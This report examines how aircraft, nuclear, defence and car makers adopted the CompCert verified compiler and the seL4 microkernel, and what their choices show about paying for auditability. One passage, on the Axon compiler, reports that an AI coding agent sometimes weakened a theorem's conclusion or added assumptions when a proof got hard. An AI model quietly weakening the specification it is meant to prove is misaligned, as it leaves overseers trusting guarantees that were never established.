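# What industry's uptake of verified compilers and kernels shows about willingness to pay for auditability

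## What is a verified toolchain, and what does it mean to pay for auditability?

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code, the instructions a processor runs. Most programs also depend on a kernel, the core of an operating system, which allocates memory and processor time and keeps programs from damaging one another. A microkernel is a kernel reduced to the few functions that must run with full privileges. A mistake in a compiler or kernel can break every program that relies on it, however carefully those programs were written.

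Researchers have tried to rule out such mistakes by mathematical proof since the 1960s. Two of the results, the C compiler CompCert and the microkernel seL4, have found industrial users. A verified compiler has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. "Machine-checked" means that a proof assistant, a program such as Coq, has checked every step. A verified toolchain is the set of compilers, kernels and checkers that a company uses to build a product, with such proofs covering at least the critical parts.

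### What an optimiser does to a few lines of C

An optimisation is a change that a compiler makes to code so that it runs faster or takes less space. Take this small function:

```c
int has_room(int a) {
    int b = 100;
    if (a + b > a)
        return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

The function is meant to check whether 100 can be added to `a` without exceeding the largest value an `int` can hold. An `int` usually has 32 bits, which makes that limit 2,147,483,647. On ordinary processors a larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the comparison should fail and the function should return 0.

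An optimiser works on this in small steps. Constant propagation replaces each use of `b` with 100. A simplification then turns `a + 100 > a` into `100 > 0`, which is always true. That makes `return 0` unreachable, so the optimiser deletes it, along with the line that sets `b`, which nothing uses any more. Only `return 1` remains, so the function is shorter and faster but no longer performs the author's check.

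The compiler is allowed to make this simplification because the C standard gives no meaning to certain program actions, called undefined behaviour, and lets the compiler assume they never happen. Overflow of a signed number is one of them. Popescu and Lopes (2025) use almost the same comparison as their example in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*. They trace the rule to C's early years, when its designers wanted each operation to compile to a single instruction on every machine, but machines handled overflow differently. Other undefined cases are errors that would take too much computation to detect, such as reaching past the end of an array.

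Programmers have sometimes objected to this. In *Bug 30475* (2007), a user of GCC, one of the two big free C compilers, complained that it had deleted this sort of overflow check. The reply was that the standard leaves signed overflow undefined, and that he should use unsigned numbers or a compiler flag. It is also doubtful that the freedom makes programs much faster. Popescu and Lopes modified LLVM, the other big free compiler, so that they could switch off its use of undefined behaviour one class at a time. Using undefined behaviour can speed up one kind of loop by up to 40% on some processors, but they found minimal overall gains across 24 real programs.

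### What the proof promises

The CompCert compiler comes with a proof of semantic preservation, which Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) define in *CompCert* roughly as follows. If the compiler turns source code S into compiled code C without reporting an error, then every observable behaviour of C is either one that S allows or an improvement on one, meaning that something more defined has replaced undefined behaviour. Observable behaviour covers whether the program ends normally, stops on a runtime error or runs forever, together with the trace of its inputs and outputs. It doesn't include running time, so slow compiled code can be just as correct as fast code.

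Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give the formulas. Write S ⇓ B for "program S can show behaviour B". The strictest demand would be that source and output behave identically:

∀B, S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B

Real C cannot meet it. The language often leaves the order of evaluation open, and a compiler has to pick one order, so the output can do fewer things than the source allows. An optimiser may also remove an error altogether. In an example from Kästner and colleagues, a program has an array with two places, `t[0]` and `t[1]`, and writes a 1 into `t[2]`. A literal translation overwrites whatever lies next in memory. That may be harmless padding, or it may be the address to which the function should return, and then anything can happen. An optimiser that notices that nothing ever reads `t` drops the write, and the program ends normally. The usable demand, in slightly simplified form, is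 therefore one-directional and conditional:

if S is safe, then ∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B

"Safe" means that no possible run of S does anything undefined.

The theorem has two limits. It does not rule out bugs in the source program, which a correct compiler will faithfully preserve. It also holds only for the definition of C it uses. CompCert's formal definition makes signed overflow wrap, so a correct optimiser for that definition has to respect the check in `has_room`. GCC follows the C standard, under which a correct compiler may delete the check.

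### Proving the translator or checking its work

A team can get this guarantee by proving the compiler once, for every program it will ever accept. With S ≈ C for "C preserves the meaning of S", the theorem reads:

∀S, C: Comp(S) = OK(C) ⇒ S ≈ C

The team can instead leave the compiler unproved and run a separate program, a validator, on each result, accepting C only when Validate(S, C) is true. This is called translation validation, or credible compilation when the transformation supplies a certificate, an argument for its own correctness that the validator checks. A validator will sometimes reject a correct translation. But if the team proves the validator correct, any code that passes has as strong a guarantee as the output of a fully proved compiler.

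Real verified compilers mix the two approaches. *DeCompCert* (2026) gives the example of CompCert's register allocator, which decides which values sit in the processor's few registers and which go to memory. The allocator itself has no proof, but a proved validator checks its result every time. Monniaux (2024) explains in *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* that this is attractive because a proof can be much larger than the procedure it covers, and someone must generally repair it whenever the procedure changes.

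The only direct measurement of the difference so far comes from *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026). Rinard supervised an AI coding agent as it built the optimisations that emptied `has_room` (constant propagation and the removal of unreachable code and dead assignments) in both ways. Proving them took roughly ten times the effort of checking them, or between 3.5 and 4.3 times when the work on the shared checker was included. The proved versions also ran more slowly, which Rinard attributes to the agent choosing algorithms that were easier to prove. Checking, however, takes time at every compilation, and here it took longer than the optimising itself. The study covered one compiler and three simple optimisations, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. But the finding that proving takes more effort fits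 what compiler builders already did by instinct, which was to prove the simple passes and check the complicated ones.

Both routes leave something to trust. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines each of these parts for CompCert. They include Coq's proof checker, the tools that turn Coq code into a runnable program, parts of the front end that reads the C text, and the formal descriptions of C and the processor. They also include the code that prints the assembly instructions, and the ordinary assembler and linker.

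None of the problems they found were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage of compilation, where unproved code expands and prints instructions. One bug printed the operands of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. Another, in a routine for copying blocks of memory, silently produced wrong code on four processor families. This is good evidence that the proof prevents bugs in the code it covers and that the remaining bugs are mostly in the unproved code.

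Output checking requires trusting the checker (unless someone has proved it correct), its models of the two languages and any solver it calls. The main example is seL4. GCC compiled its C code, and a separate tool then matched that code against the binary. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) notes that this still requires trusting the tool, its semantic models and the automatic logic solvers, one of which returned an unsound answer during the experiments. Even so, seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, considered this safer than using CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé quote him as explaining that CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and nobody can be certain that the two give C the same meaning.

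Neither method helps if the model is wrong or the fault lies outside it. *Testing and Verification of Quantum Compilers through Assurance Contracts and Evidence* (2026) points out that a change in packaging or integration code can break a quantum compiler's guarantee even though the proved transformation is still correct.

### Three meanings of auditability

Auditability is how far someone other than the maker can check what a product does. People use the word in at least three senses. It can mean that a person can read and understand the artefact. It can mean traceability, where an inspector can follow each line back to the requirement that called for it, even if nobody understands the whole. Or it can mean that a machine can check a proof about the artefact, perhaps without anyone reading the artefact itself.

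Monniaux writes that safety-critical industries traditionally compiled with most or all optimisations off, so that the machine code followed the source closely and people could examine it. MTU, a German maker of diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear plants, ran its former compiler without optimisation partly for traceability. It switched optimisation on when it moved to CompCert. Optimised machine code is generally harder to follow by eye, but CompCert's correctness proof replaced that inspection. The code can still be traced, because CompCert can carry annotations from the source to the machine code, but this is a separate feature that a customer has to want and use.

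*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent wrote a whole compiler, Axon, and its proofs in 34 days. Rinard reports that the proofs removed any need to examine the verified code, and that he did not examine it.

He still sees a need to audit specifications and unproved parts, and his own project shows why. When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion or added an assumption. A test rather than a proof caught the compiler using a register that Apple's macOS reserves, because the formal model described the processor and had no obvious place for operating system rules. With a proof, somebody still has to read and understand the statement of what it establishes, but that statement is usually much shorter than the product they would otherwise have to read.

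A proof lets the maker ship something that no one could comfortably read, so buying a proof is different from buying readability and can be close to the opposite. That firms have paid for proofs is therefore weak evidence that they would pay for designs people can follow. From here on, "auditable pipeline" means a design process in which an outsider can inspect, or a machine can check, every step from specification to product. This definition deliberately covers both kinds of checking, so it matters in each case which kind the buyer was getting.

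### Reading a price off a purchase

Willingness to pay is the highest price a buyer would accept for something. Nobody publishes that number for verified compilers, so one has to infer it from what buyers did. Buyers also give up much more than the licence fee for auditability. They accept lower speed, missing features, migration work, delays, and less freedom of design.

Kästner and colleagues show several of these at MTU. CompCert at that time had no loop optimisations or instruction scheduling, which made its compiled code slower than it would have been with them. It also did not accept the old compiler's special marking for functions that handle interrupts, so MTU had to write that code by hand in assembly. The build process and the linker's control file needed changes too, but the C source needed only one, because MTU already wrote in a narrow subset of the language. A firm that used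 more of the language would have had to rewrite more code or give up constructs that its programmers like. Delay is harder to see in a single migration, but it follows from the upkeep that Monniaux describes, because a new optimisation has to wait until someone has proved it or built a proved checker for it.

The same feature of a verified toolchain can be a drawback for one buyer and a benefit for another, depending on what each would otherwise use. MTU had been using unoptimised code, so CompCert's output was faster than what it had. A company that would otherwise use GCC at full optimisation should expect slower code.

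This makes purchases awkward evidence. Let *a* be what a buyer would give for auditability itself and *r* what the rest of the package is worth to it. The rest may include faster code. It may also include certification credit, a regulator's agreement that evidence from the tool can replace tests or reviews that it would otherwise require. If the buyer pays a total price P, the purchase shows only that

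a + r ≥ P, or equivalently a ≥ P − r

Suppose a firm gives up 100 for a verified compiler that saves it 80 in testing and 30 in hardware. It would have bought the compiler even if it cared nothing for auditability. MTU's engineers and their co-authors name two main benefits, higher confidence in the code and significantly better performance, but we can't tell from the purchase alone how much each one mattered. A refusal is also ambiguous. If the buyer knew about the offer, refusing it shows that *a* + *r* was less than *P*, but *a* could still be large.

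Certification credit complicates this further. It exists because a regulator wants the checking done, so the demand behind the sale is real, but much of it may be the regulator's rather than the firm's. Better evidence comes from cases where no rule rewards the proof and the product gains nothing from it except auditability, or where the price drops and we can see who changes their mind.

This report uses the record of verified compilers and kernels to examine a choice that AI design developers may face. These are organisations that build or use AI to produce engineering artefacts such as code, circuits or mechanical parts. Suppose one of them runs an auditable pipeline, and a competitor gets better-performing designs from a process that no outsider can check. Would the developer keep its pipeline, and how much performance would it give up before it stopped?

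## Why did aircraft and nuclear suppliers adopt the CompCert compiler?

CompCert's best-known industrial users already had a checkable design process that made their code slower. Airbus is the best-documented case. Since the A320, computers on its aircraft have turned the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and Airbus compiled the software for those computers with every optimisation switched off. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues) describes this practice and a first trial of CompCert in 2011.

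### Why Airbus switched optimisation off

DO-178 is the aviation industry's standard for airborne software. It sorts software into levels from A to E by how much harm a failure could do, with level A for software whose failure endangers the whole aircraft. AdaCore, which sells compilers to avionics companies, says the current version, DO-178C, isn't formally required for certification in the United States, though in practice manufacturers treat it as if it were.

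At level A, the maker has to trace each requirement to the source code and from there to the object code, the compiler's output. An inspector should be able to see that all the required behaviour is there and that the compiler has added nothing else. Some compilers add code, for example to check array bounds.

Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict kind of test coverage. For a decision such as `on_ground && speed < 80`, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This is easy to follow in the source code, where both conditions are visible. But an optimiser may merge them into one calculation without a branch, so tests that cover the source code may not cover the object code.

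DO-178B, the version of the standard in force at the time, allowed a manufacturer to use an optimising compiler if it did enough extra verification on the output or qualified the compiler. Qualifying a compiler means showing that its makers planned, built and checked it about as carefully as the flight software itself. Airbus could not qualify its compiler because it had bought it and didn't know the internals. It also could not recheck all the object code after every build, because its teams had to be able to code and verify a million-line program within a few days.

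Airbus avoided both by keeping the object code predictable. Its engineers draw the flight control laws in SCADE, a graphical language, by connecting blocks such as additions, filters and delays. Airbus calls these blocks symbols. A code generator, which Airbus built and qualified itself, turns each symbol into a fixed piece of C. With optimisation off, the compiler translates each symbol into one of a few constant patterns. Airbus tested those patterns thoroughly once, and after each build it only had to confirm that every symbol in the object code matched a tested pattern.

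A symbol that adds two numbers, for example, compiles to four instructions:

```
lfd  f3, 8(r1)     ; load the first number from memory
lfd  f4, 16(r1)    ; load the second number
fadd f5, f4, f3    ; add them
stfd f5, 24(r1)    ; store the sum in memory
```

Often the symbol before this one has just computed the two numbers, and the next one will use the sum. An optimiser can then keep all three values in registers, leaving only the `fadd` line. The code is faster, but its form now depends on the neighbouring symbols, so there is no longer a short list of patterns to test.

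Optimisation would also have disrupted the timing analysis. Airbus has to show that every task finishes within its allotted time, so it computes a worst-case execution time (WCET), a safe upper bound on how long the code can take. Its tool, a3, sometimes needs a hint, such as that a register holds a number between 0 and 9 at a certain instruction. Airbus generated these hints automatically, locating each instruction by counting bytes from the start of the pattern, which only works if the pattern never changes.

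The code was slower, and programmers had to assign registers by hand in the symbol library to recover some of the speed. Airbus also chose a single-core processor much simpler than modern ones, partly because it was easier to verify.

### CompCert's passes and the limits of its proof

CompCert translates C into machine code in 20 passes, using 11 intermediate languages. Kästner and colleagues group the passes into four phases. The parser reads the C text, and a front end then fixes the order of evaluation and simplifies the program. A back end of 12 passes does all the optimising and most of the processor-specific work. An ordinary assembler and linker then produce the executable.

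Each of CompCert's front-end and back-end passes has its own proof. The proof relates the steps the pass's output can take to those its input can take, which establishes that the two programs behave alike. Chaining these proofs together shows the same for the whole translation. The result is about 100,000 lines of Coq and took six person-years.

CompCert's proof does not cover undefined behaviour, preprocessing, parts of the parsing, or the assembler and linker, so a buyer who wants end-to-end assurance needs more tools. AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, also sells Astrée, which can prove that a C program is free of runtime errors such as overflow. Its Valex tool disassembles the finished executable and compares it with the assembly code that CompCert generated.

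Coq also has bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year, but they consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers have accidentally relied on one.

The theorem was also too weak for Airbus. It guarantees that compilation preserves a program's inputs and outputs, but an optimiser may still blur the boundaries between symbols inside the program, and Airbus verifies its software symbol by symbol. The CompCert developers and Airbus therefore added an annotation mechanism that lets a programmer mark a point in the C code and name variables there. CompCert's formal definition of C treats the mark as printing those variables, so the proof has to show that compilation preserves their values and the mark's place in the sequence of inputs and outputs. The mark produces no instruction in the assembly code, only a comment giving the register or memory address of each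 variable.

When such comments mark the start and end of every symbol, the proof guarantees that the symbols run in the original order with the same inputs and results. Airbus hoped it could then test a symbol once and apply the result to every form the optimiser might give it. The timing tool could read its hints from the same comments.

### What the Airbus trials found

In the 2011 trial, Airbus compiled about 2,500 files from a prototype close to real flight control software. It used CompCert and three settings of its existing compiler. These are the changes relative to the existing compiler with optimisation off:

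| Compiler | WCET | Code size | Cache reads | Cache writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, optimised except for register allocation | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% | +23.4% |
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% | −65.1% |
| Existing, fully optimised | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% | −76.6% |

Nearly all the gain came from register allocation, which removes loads and stores like those in the addition example. CompCert's lack of loop optimisations mattered little because this software needed little optimisation beyond register allocation. Bedin França and colleagues even considered the modest optimisation an advantage, since it helps preserve the control flow of the source code.

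In a larger study, *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012) compiled about 3,600 files that together did the work of a whole flight control program. This time they used the new annotations. The average WCET per task was 10.6% lower and code size was 13.8% smaller than with the existing compiler, which was run without optimisation, as Airbus did for a real program.

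Diagram sheets with a middling WCET improved by 12.6%, but those with the largest WCET improved by only 3.8%, because many of them spend their time waiting for hardware. Even with its optimiser off, the old compiler sometimes generated better instructions than CompCert. The average gains are also lower than in 2011. The annotations may be part of the reason, since they force the compiler to keep values it could otherwise discard, but the program and the version of CompCert had also changed, so the effect of the annotations can't be separated.

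CompCert's lead developer, Xavier Leroy, co-wrote both papers, and another of its developers, Sandrine Blazy, co-wrote the second, so they had an interest in CompCert doing well. But the software and the baseline came from Airbus, and the papers include the cases where CompCert did worse. Airbus kept the name of its existing compiler confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

### MTU's generator controller

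The MTU software that moved to CompCert controls generator engines of up to 7 megawatts each. It has only safety functions, which are to keep the engine stopped or hold it at the speed the plant operator demands.

Apart from speed, MTU had reason to switch because new bugs kept turning up in its old compiler, which was otherwise well proven. The engineers had to evaluate each bug and sometimes change their code and review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could either pay it to check whether bugs discovered in later versions were also in the old one, or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite. Kästner and colleagues describe both options as costly and unsatisfactory.

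CompCert reduced processor load by about 28% and worst-case stack memory use by about 40%. Worst-case execution time fell most for the main control function, by 41%, and by around 20% for the interrupt routines. The C source needed only one change because MTU's strict coding rules excluded features such as unions and bit fields and restricted the code to integer arithmetic.

MTU's engineers give no result for the old compiler with its optimiser on, so it isn't clear how much of the gain any optimiser would have delivered. CompCert also used a more compact way of addressing memory, which the old compiler had not. Employees of the vendor, AbsInt, co-wrote the paper with MTU's engineers and CompCert's developers, and an AbsInt tool computed the execution times.

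According to AbsInt's *Structure of CompCert*, MTU qualified the compiler in November 2017. The main standard was IEC 60880, which covers software for the most important safety functions in nuclear plants. MTU's own rules for qualifying a tool require a structured development process, good experience among users, and validation. To validate CompCert, MTU's engineers tested the preprocessor with a test suite, relied on the proof for compilation, and used Valex to check the assembler and linker.

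Despite the proof, MTU still ran its full set of functional tests, first in a simulator, and ran a public test suite on the compiler to check the parts the proof didn't cover. AbsInt's chief executive, Christian Ferdinand, said in 2018 that common safety standards require testing for qualification. He didn't expect the tests to find bugs in the verified code, but said they would help confirm that CompCert's formal definition of C was right.

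### Why aviation credit took 18 years

CompCert's news page dates the first public release to March 2008. The French research institute Inria, where Leroy's team had developed the compiler, licensed it to AbsInt in June 2014, and AbsInt launched it as a product in September 2015. The nuclear qualification came two years later, but the aviation qualification did not come until early 2026.

The aircraft are the ATR 42 and 72, regional turboprops, and the software runs on their new Multi-Function Computer. AbsInt's announcement, reprinted by Aerospace Innovations as *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), describes this as the first time anyone could claim certification credit from using a compiler for critical avionics software. This credit lets an applicant who has proved a property of the C code skip some of the tests that would normally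 show it again on the object code.

The certification credit depends on three documents. DO-178C lists what the maker must show, DO-333 sets out how formal proofs can count towards it, and DO-330 governs the qualification of tools. All three came out in 2011, after CompCert first appeared. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative.

In *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?*, Leroy (2014) passed on feedback from the aircraft industry. Even with the new rules, he called the question in his title "very hypothetical", because nobody had ever tried to qualify a C compiler and doing so might not be economically viable.

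He explains the difficulty in his slides. DO-330 grades tools by the damage they can do. A compiler can put an error into the flight software, so for level A software it gets the strictest grade, TQL-1. A tool that can at worst fail to detect an error gets one of the two lightest, TQL-4 or TQL-5. CompCert's proof removes much of the TQL-1 work, because nobody has to discuss the intermediate languages or the optimisations. But someone still has to show that the formal definitions of C and assembly are correct, and the definition of C is large and complicated. The front end is also unproved, and there is no high-level specification to check it against.

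The industry was comfortable with Coq as a checker, because anyone can recheck the proofs it produces. But Coq also generates the CompCert program from the verified definitions, and Leroy described this step as "highly suspect" for certification. He thought engineers would probably have to review the generated code by hand. Monniaux and Boulmé later wrote that they knew of no bug in it that could make CompCert produce wrong code.

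The proof also didn't quite match DO-178's requirements. Traceability requires the object code to do what the source prescribes and contain nothing extra. CompCert's theorem covers only behaviour, so it would still hold if a compiler inserted code that never runs. Working habits also differed, since mathematicians define something and immediately prove things about it, while the preferred practice in avionics is for one team to develop and another to verify.

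No company sold or supported CompCert until 2014, which probably contributed to the delay too. MTU's trouble with its old compiler shows why a manufacturer would care about commercial support. Qualification also depends on the timetable of an aircraft programme, because it applies to a particular product. In 2018, *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) named the ATR computer as one of Airbus's next projects for a new development process that included a verified compiler. The qualification came eight years later, and the CompCert project described it as "a huge effort" by AbsInt with guidance from Airbus.

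MTU probably adopted CompCert sooner because it set its own criteria for qualifying tools. It had also known for more than five years that CompCert could handle the kind of C it wrote.

Some of the aviation work should be reusable, since AbsInt now sells a kit of qualification material. If the long delay came mostly from work that only had to be done once, the next aircraft computer should follow much faster. If the next one also takes years, much of the work has to be repeated for each project, and the credit is worth less than the announcement suggests.

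Airbus committed itself well before it could claim any certification credit, but it expected to earn some. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) reports that the new process was by then mandatory for all new avionics software that Airbus developed in-house. Three products were under way with about 60 developers, and the certification authority had accepted the plans. The 2019 slides list CompCert as contributing to compliance with DO-333, and according to the 2018 paper, Airbus was counting on the compiler to remove the level A analysis that traces source code to object code.

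### Did CompCert lower a price they were already paying?

One reading of this history is that these buyers had long been paying for auditability in lost speed, and that CompCert gave them the same thing for less. The 2011 trial allows a rough calculation. Unoptimised code had a WCET about 22.5% longer than fully optimised code from the same compiler. For CompCert's code the difference was about 7.8%, so roughly two-thirds of the penalty disappeared. (The gap depends on the comparison. AbsInt itself says that CompCert's code is about 20% slower than GCC's at optimisation level 3.)

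Speed alone does not seem to explain Airbus's interest in CompCert. Airbus already had a compiler that could have cut its software's worst-case execution time (WCET) by 18.4%, but it left the optimiser off. It became interested in optimisation when it found CompCert, which optimised less but came with a proof of correctness.

It is harder to say what Airbus got in return for the 22.5%. DO-178B let Airbus use optimised code if it verified the result, but Airbus judged the verification too expensive and accepted slower code. This shows that slower code cost Airbus less than checking fast code. It doesn't show how much speed Airbus would have given up if certification had let it ship fast code unchecked. In the notation of the previous section, with *P* now the cost of the slower code, Airbus's choice implies that *a* + *r* ≥ *P*. But *r* includes permission to sell the aircraft, which is worth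 so much that *a*, the value of auditability itself, could be almost anything.

Leroy's account of his conversations suggests that the industry was not looking for more assurance than it had. When researchers promised stronger guarantees than testing could give, companies replied that avionics software had no known flaws and that the industry had perfected testing. They were more interested in spending less on unit tests, retesting faster after a change, and using better algorithms that they couldn't test well enough. They also saw some value in evidence that complements testing. This account is weak evidence by itself because it comes from a compiler author's partly humorous slides.

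Airbus's own papers suggest that cutting costs was one reason for adoption. Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70% of development cost in 2018 and rising, and they describe the new process as a way to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% with no loss of safety. They had not reached that target, but were confident of a 50% productivity gain on the first two projects.

Airbus was also unusually well placed to benefit from a verified compiler. It had been bringing formal verification tools into avionics development since 2001 (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues), and by 2019 its developers were verifying 98.5% of their 3,315 new C functions by proof rather than by unit test (Brahmi and colleagues). Those proofs are about C code, and they apply to the object code only if the compiler is trustworthy. A verified compiler therefore made this work more valuable, whereas a company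 that verifies its software only by testing would get much less from one.

Airbus cared about more than cost. It wanted any new verification strategy to be at least as safe as the old one, and it helped add the annotations so that it could still follow each symbol. Bedin França and colleagues noted in 2012 that engineers could still compare source and object code in the traditional way with CompCert, because its optimisations barely change the structure of the code. So Airbus gained a machine-checked proof and kept most of its traceability. The case doesn't show whether Airbus would have accepted a proof for code that its engineers could no longer trace.

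This interpretation fits MTU less well. MTU had given up speed partly for traceability, but maintaining its old compiler was a separate expense, and CompCert seemed likely to reduce both the speed loss and the maintenance cost.

Adopting CompCert also partly replaced a recurring disadvantage with an initial expense. Slower code affects every product, while the costs of qualification, new annotation tools and training come largely at the start. Each Airbus developer needed 12 days of training on the new process as a whole. Only a company that builds several certified products can spread these costs across them. It is unknown whether the ATR project's savings have exceeded its costs, because the announcements give neither the cost of the qualification nor the amount of testing it saved.

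## Where is the seL4 kernel used, and who paid for it?

CompCert's industrial users pay a company for the compiler. The seL4 microkernel has been free since its developers open-sourced the code in 2014, and its proofs are free too. It is also fast. In *seL4*, its lead designer, Heiser (2026), calls it the benchmark for microkernel performance. If price and speed were the only obstacles to companies using proved software, seL4 should be very common by now.

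### What seL4 isolates and what its proofs cover

In a conventional system such as Linux, drivers, file systems and networking run inside the kernel with full privileges, so a bug in any of them can expose the whole machine. seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of privileged code. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, which the kernel isolates from one another.

seL4 uses capabilities to control what each program can access. A capability is a token that gives a program access to one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program, and fixes what the program may do with it. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle in which a complete copy of Linux runs the camera and the Wi-Fi, while separate programs handle the radio, the encryption and the vehicle's control network. An attacker who takes over Linux gains every capability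 that Linux holds, but cannot reach the control network if the designer gave Linux no channel to it.

The kernel's rules for memory are equally strict. At start-up it gives all free memory to the first program. After that, a program must supply the memory for anything it has the kernel create, such as a new thread, so no program can use up the kernel's memory and leave none for the others.

The central proof dates from 2009 and shows that the kernel's C code does only what its formal specification allows. Translation validation extends this to the machine code that GCC produces:

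behaviours of the binary ⊆ behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the specification

Further proofs show that a suitably configured system enforces integrity (no program changes data without permission), availability (no program blocks another's access to its resources) and confidentiality (no program obtains information without permission). The developers also computed the kernel's worst-case execution time.

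All this assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long something takes.

### What the proof cost

According to Heiser, the first correctness proof took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools, and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, puts the total for design, documentation, coding, tools and proof at about 25 person-years. NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the group then worked, estimated in slides that traditional engineering would take four to six person-years. The slides also report that testing had found 16 bugs, while verification found 160 in the C code and about 300 more in the design and the specification.

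*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, analyses the group's own costs. Heiser summarised the result in a 2016 post on his blog, microkerneldude, titled *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*. Designing, writing and proving seL4 cost less than $400 per line, excluding one-off investments in tools and proof libraries. Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that a similar university team had written a few years earlier, cost a third to a half as much.

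Heiser also claims that the effort was no higher than for conventional high-assurance software. The usual comparison is with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. By an industry rule of thumb, its second-highest level, level 6, costs $1,000 per line, so seL4 would cost $8.7 million. In earlier slides, NICTA estimated $87 million for the same level, ten times the group's later figure, compared with $6 million for the seL4 verification project.

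The comparison is also rough because the two sums cover different work. In his lecture *Verification and seL4* (2023), Heiser attributes the rule of thumb to Green Hills, which sells a competing operating system. The rule includes the cost of evaluation and certification, but the seL4 figures do not. The proof still looks affordable next to $8.7 million.

None of seL4's users had to pay for the original proof. Heiser says only a component with so many possible uses could justify the effort. Users do have to pay for the rest of the operating system.

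### Demonstrations and government users

The best-known uses of seL4 are demonstrations funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), engineers rebuilt the software of existing vehicles around seL4. The vehicles included army trucks, a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

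At the final demonstration, professional hackers attacked the helicopter in flight. They started with full access to the camera feed and the means to crash the virtual machine it ran in (a simulated computer that can run a whole operating system). According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, they could not disturb the flight. In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and challenged people to steal it, but nobody succeeded.

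The helicopter was a hard test of isolation because the attackers started inside the machine. It is much weaker evidence of demand, since a research agency paid and nobody had to sell the result. The seL4 Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the kernel, lists both events as "tech demos".

DARPA is now paying for work that is closer to a product. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that his team ran the company's mission software for military drones on seL4, but so far only in a simulation that included the real hardware.

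Some government users have gone beyond demonstrations. By 2020, Heiser, Klein and Andronick could cite a secure communication device approved for defence use up to "secret". In *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021), another post on microkerneldude, Heiser wrote that the Australian Army used seL4-based devices from Penten, a Canberra company, every day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began looking at seL4 in 2016 and has since helped build products with it. Few details are public. These users clearly want strong isolation, but they expect well-equipped attackers, so their choices are a poor guide to what an ordinary company would pay.

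### NIO's cars and MEP's voice system

Private buyers are harder to find. The Foundation describes three commercial products. Two are an operating system and a design tool for people building on seL4. The third is SureVoice Solid, part of a system that air-traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. Its maker, MEP, says it chose seL4 to guarantee availability around the clock and to keep the system's functions separate. MEP could want a kernel that doesn't fail for those reasons without caring whether outsiders could check its product.

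The largest private user is NIO, a Chinese maker of electric cars. Its operating system, SkyOS, is a family of systems. Wang (2023), in *OS for Software Defined Vehicle*, shows seL4 in two of them: SkyOS-M, for tasks with high safety and real-time demands, and SkyOS-H, which runs virtual machines. Qu (2024), in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*, says work on SkyOS-M began in 2021 with two or three people and a prototype. The team later grew to about 40. The first car with SkyOS-M, the ONVO L60, went into mass production in September 2024.

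The kernel had a limited role in that car. Qu, who leads NIO's platform software, said it handled body control and that the company hoped to extend it to other functions. The driver-assistance computer ran NVIDIA's own operating system, according to NVIDIA's *Bon Voyage*. Qu also said that more than 600,000 cars had SkyOS, but most of these can't have contained seL4, because NIO had been shipping other members of the SkyOS family since 2022. By September 2025 SkyOS was in cars from all three of NIO's brands, according to ChinaEVHome's *NIO's SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025). Heiser says the seL4-based system has since reached several refreshed models.

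In a 2024 interview, which KrASIA published in English, NIO vice-president Wang Qiyan explained why the company wrote an operating system. In 2020, customers were complaining about their cars' network connection. NIO traced the trouble to a European supplier's communication module but could not find the fault because the module was a black box. The two companies' teams had to meet daily until they found it. Wang said NIO could have solved the problem in two days if the code had been its own.

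He also said that cars are moving from dozens of small computers to a few large ones, which need software that can share them. Another reason he gave was that a common platform makes it easier to maintain many models for years and saves money on parts. He didn't mention seL4 or proofs, only that a small part of SkyOS was open source.

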